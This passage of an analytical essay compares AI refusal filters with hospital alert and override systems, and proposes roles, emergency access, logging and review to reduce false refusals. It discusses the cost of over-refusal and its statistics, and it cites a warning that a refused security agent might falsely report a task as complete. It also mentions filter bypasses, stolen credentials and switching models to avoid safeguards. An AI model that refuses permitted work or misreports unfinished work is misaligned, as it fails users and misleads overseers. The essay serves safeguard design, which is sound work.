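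Al Wahsh and colleagues write that anyone who proposes a new alert at the Mayo Clinic has to report on its value within three months. AI providers could set a similar deadline for every filter they widen in a hurry. The filter that Anthropic trained in June to block the technique Amazon had reported would have been a good candidate, because Anthropic knew then that it would flag ordinary coding and debugging more often.

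### Absolute blocks, roles and emergencies

In the Pennsylvania warfarin trial, a nearly hard stop changed far more orders than a phone call did, but it also delayed treatment for several patients. The clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed accepted strict alerts for the worst dangers. "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable," one said. They had much less patience with strict alerts about minor risks. (Only four of the 444 or so clinicians who got the first invitation agreed to take part, so the views of the rest may differ.)

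For AI models, this suggests keeping absolute blocks for requests that no job could justify, such as extortion or the mass destruction of data, and letting verified users override other refusals. For cases in between, hospitals use soft stops, which a prescriber can override by typing a reason that goes into a signed record. AI providers mostly have no equivalent, and adding one for anonymous users would delay an attacker by only a few seconds, because the provider couldn't check the reason given.

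A soft stop might still work inside a company account. If an employee's request looked risky but could easily be legitimate, the employee would give a reason and continue, and the company would later review a sample of these requests. No public evidence shows how well this would work, and employees might type nonsense instead of a reason, as doctors in the Saudi hospitals often did.

If the same people keep needing exceptions, they probably need a different role. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital where staff could open records beyond their normal permissions by giving a reason. Staff did this routinely. The logs were too large to check for misuse, and many of the reasons were uninformative. But the informative ones showed which kinds of access staff regularly lacked, and the hospital could have used them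 to redesign its roles.

A company can use its refusals in the same way. If the model repeatedly refuses malware analysis for the same five people, they need verified access. They don't have to wait for refusals, because Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. For companies approved for all three tiers, Anthropic recommends the widest access only for the small group whose work the middle tier still blocks. It recommends the middle tier for penetration testers, the lowest for the rest of the security team and for developers who do some security work, and no tier for everyone else. While a company waits for approval for a higher tier, it can use a lower one if it qualifies.

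The hospital practice of assigning roles transfers well because it replaces a user's typed claim with one that somebody has checked. But roles belong to accounts, which attackers can steal. Some of the misuse that Anthropic has detected involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief with a nurse's password still has to reach the medicine cabinet, but a thief with an analyst's login can use the analyst's looser filters from anywhere. The login and device requirements for verified access are therefore part of the safeguard.

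Roles don't cover every emergency, so hospitals also use "break the glass" access. Staff can open a restricted record at once, and someone reviews the access later. HL7, which sets standards for health data, includes an audit trigger for this kind of access in its model of what a health record system should do.

The later review often doesn't happen. For *Handling of personal information*, Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, surveyed clinics and pharmacies that had used emergency access to the national health record in 2022, according to the system's logs. Of those that responded, 65% said they hadn't used it that year. Only 28% made a record each time, and fewer than 13% reviewed the access logs. Many had written policies that required records, but almost half of those kept none. Few gave reasons the law would not allow, but an organization that doesn't know it used emergency access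 can't know why.

Whenever someone uses emergency access, the national system automatically notifies the agency that runs it, without relying on the clinics. The agency can then ask for an explanation.

A similar arrangement would have suited Hugging Face in July. A provider could verify a company in advance and, once the company declared an incident, loosen the cybersecurity filters for named employees for, say, three days. The provider would get an automatic notice, and the company would have to account for every request that the normal filters would have blocked. Anthropic's program page doesn't describe such an option, although an approved company can give more colleagues access without a new application.

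Emergency access is safer when a later review can limit the damage. A clinic can discipline someone who opened a record without good reason, and the damage is usually a breach of one person's privacy. Nobody can take back a working exploit or instructions for making a pathogen. Emergency access therefore makes sense for reading logs and analyzing malware, but not for the most dangerous work in biology. Providers should also limit it to organizations they have already checked, because attackers would claim emergencies too.

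### Explaining the refusal and logging what follows

Clinicians respond better to an alert that helps them act on the problem. *Why do users override alerts?* contrasts a flu vaccine reminder with a button for ordering the vaccine and an alert that only displays a worrying score. One of the Brigham clinicians said the best alerts "bring up the order for you".

A randomized trial, *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, gives this some support. It compared a commercial alert about beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, with a version the researchers had designed more carefully. Clinicians dismissed 71% of the commercial alerts outright but only 38% of the redesigned ones. They prescribed the drug after 15 of the 106 redesigned alerts and after none of the 59 commercial ones. The trial compared whole designs, so it can't show how much any single feature helped.

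A useful refusal would name the category that triggered it, offer whatever help is still allowed, such as an explanation instead of working code, and tell the user whom to contact. In a company, that would usually be the administrator who manages access. Easy access to such a person helped the nurses in Tucker's experiment follow the rules.

Explaining a refusal may also help attackers. Anthropic gave this as a reason for hiding one of Fable's safeguards in June, but soon called that "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It could tell every user the category of the refusal and the next step, and show only verified administrators which part of the request caused the block. Someone trying hundreds of variations would learn little from getting the same short notice each time.

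Automated agents need something different, because they may not stop to ask for help. Campbell and colleagues warn that a security agent whose request is refused could report the task as complete while leaving a system exposed. A company can reduce this risk by programming its agents to stop and alert a person after any refusal, including one that the model writes as ordinary text.

If the work then moves to a second model, the company should record that too, as hospitals record overrides. The gateway that Cisco Talos proposes could keep this record, provided it also stores the name of the person who asked.

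A complete log doesn't replace the provider's safeguards, which are lost when a request moves to an open-weight model on the company's machines. Monitoring under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards covers Anthropic's own models, so it wouldn't cover that request. Neither would monitoring under the similar policy that, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, OpenAI introduced a month earlier. The log would also be worth stealing, because it would contain malware, stolen credentials and details of the company's weaknesses.

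### Accepting many false refusals, and the cost when users leave

Anthropic has made the fullest public case for accepting a lot of false refusals. It says Fable can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Even a small chance of preventing an attack with a pathogen can justify wrongly refusing a very large number of biology students. Broad filters also let a provider release a model sooner, as Anthropic did with Fable.

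Refusing some probably harmless requests can also leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones, an argument with no close equivalent in hospitals. Anthropic expects people to find ways around any filter, and most of these bypasses let through only requests just inside the boundary. If the margin is wide, those requests are harmless, whereas without one a small bypass would expose something dangerous. Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers got only harmless requests through when they bypassed Fable's filter. Refusing a harmless request can therefore help protect against dangerous ones. The positive predictive value leaves out this benefit because it counts every false refusal only as an error.

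The usual reply is that safeguards protect no one if people switch to another model to avoid them. The provider can't see what defenders do on a model they host themselves, and attackers can switch too, so the filter may inconvenience defenders without stopping attackers.

The strength of this reply depends on which models people can use instead. It is fairly convincing for cybersecurity, where open-weight models can already do much of the work that filters block. Cisco Talos, which sells to defenders, says these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. The reply is much weaker for biology if Anthropic is right about what Fable can do. An attacker who has to switch to a less capable model gets less help, so the safeguard has protected people even if every legitimate biologist has switched too.

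The balance also changes over time. False refusals that keep attackers from a unique capability lose most of their value once a model without the filter can do the same thing, but they hinder legitimate users as much as before. Providers would therefore do well to reconsider a broad filter whenever a comparable open-weight model appears, as well as after complaints.

### One company's refusals over a week

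In an invented example, a company's staff send 40,000 requests a week to an AI model, which refuses 3% of them, or 1,200. Reviewers read a random 200 of the refused requests and judge 170 to be legitimate. If the sample is typical, about 1,020 of the week's refusals were false and 180, or 15%, were correct. With a sample of this size, the number of correct refusals could plausibly be from about 130 to 240.

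Most of the false refusals affect the security team, so the company gets a role exemption for that team, which removes 80% of the false refusals and leaves 204. If the model still refuses all 180 harmful requests, the share of refusals that are correct rises to 47%.

But suppose the exemption also releases ten harmful requests, perhaps because an intruder has stolen an analyst's login. The share of correct refusals falls only to 45%, so a manager who watched only that figure would hardly notice. The last column of the table shows a narrower exemption that removes 60% of the false refusals and releases nothing harmful.

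| | No exemption | Exemption, nothing harmful released | Exemption, ten harmful requests released | Narrower exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 1,020 | 204 | 204 | 408 |
| Correct refusals | 180 | 180 | 170 | 180 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 15% | 47% | 45% | 31% |
| Harmful requests released | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The broader exemption looks much better by percentage, but it lets through ten harmful requests and the narrower one lets through none, so the choice depends on what those ten requests were. The company should take the broader exemption if they asked for facts about old malware that any search engine would find, but not if answering one of them gave an intruder a working exploit for the payroll system.

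Compared with no exemption, the broader exemption avoids 816 false refusals and lets through ten harmful requests, or about 82 false refusals avoided for each harmful request. It is an improvement if answering a harmful request is less than about 82 times as bad as a false refusal. But compared with the narrower exemption, it avoids only 204 more false refusals for the same ten harmful requests, a ratio of about 20. If a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a false refusal, the broader exemption is better than no exemption but worse than the narrower one, and a company that compared it only with no exemption would choose the wrong policy. If the people behind the ten requests could easily have got the same help elsewhere, answering them does less harm and the broader exemption looks better.

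The company also has to find the ten harmful requests. Reviewers who read only refusals won't see them, because the model answered those requests. They would have to sample the 826 requests that the exemption released, which they can identify only if the provider keeps running the normal filter on the exempt accounts without blocking anything. A random sample of 50 would miss all ten more than half the time, and a sample of 200 would miss them all about 6% of the time.

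### Dividing the work

No single party can do all of this. The provider controls the filter and sees patterns across many customers, but it doesn't know why an analyst sent a particular file. The customer's administrator can find out and can decide who gets which access. Only the team knows what happened after the refusal.

| | Duties | Measures to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | State what each category should block; label every refusal; test filters before changing them; verify customers and decide appeals; offer an emergency route | False refusals by category; share of test attacks that get through; refusals of approved users; time to decide applications and appeals |
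| Customer's administrator | Apply before an incident; assign access by role and remove it when people change jobs; review samples; choose and log a fallback | Refusals by team and category; share of sampled refusals that were false; harmful requests found among those the exemption released; share of second attempts that the log captures |
| Team | Use the approved route; report refusals that stop important work; test the tools on realistic incidents | Time lost to refusals; tasks that people dropped or did by hand; moves to a model outside the approved route |

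These measures go further than the refusal rate that Cisco Talos advises companies to audit. Campbell and colleagues propose that developers also measure false refusals of authorized work, their effect on the task, and whether models respond sensibly to authorization. The first two would be more informative if customers measured them on their own work, since a test set can't measure how many hours people lose to a refusal.

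Enterprise Frontier Safeguards already divides the work of detecting misuse along these lines. A bank quoted by Anthropic says it keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags can still clear up false positives, and many customers in regulated industries insist that their own employees do this review. The same employees could also review a sample of refusals, which would require much the same training and permission to read confidential work.

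The team's part may be the hardest, because people have little reason to report a problem they have already solved. At Brigham, one clinical leader told Khan and Schnipper that users could give feedback on alerts only in a comment box, and that most of the comments were very angry. A company would probably learn more if the refusal linked to a short form with the request already attached, and if an administrator replied.

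Administrators could then send their verdicts to the provider as counts, such as 40 refusals for malware analysis in the sample, 36 of them false. The provider would learn which categories produce many false refusals without reading confidential files. Customers would be tempted to call every refusal false, so the provider would need to check some of the verdicts, with the customer's permission, before it loosened a filter for everyone.
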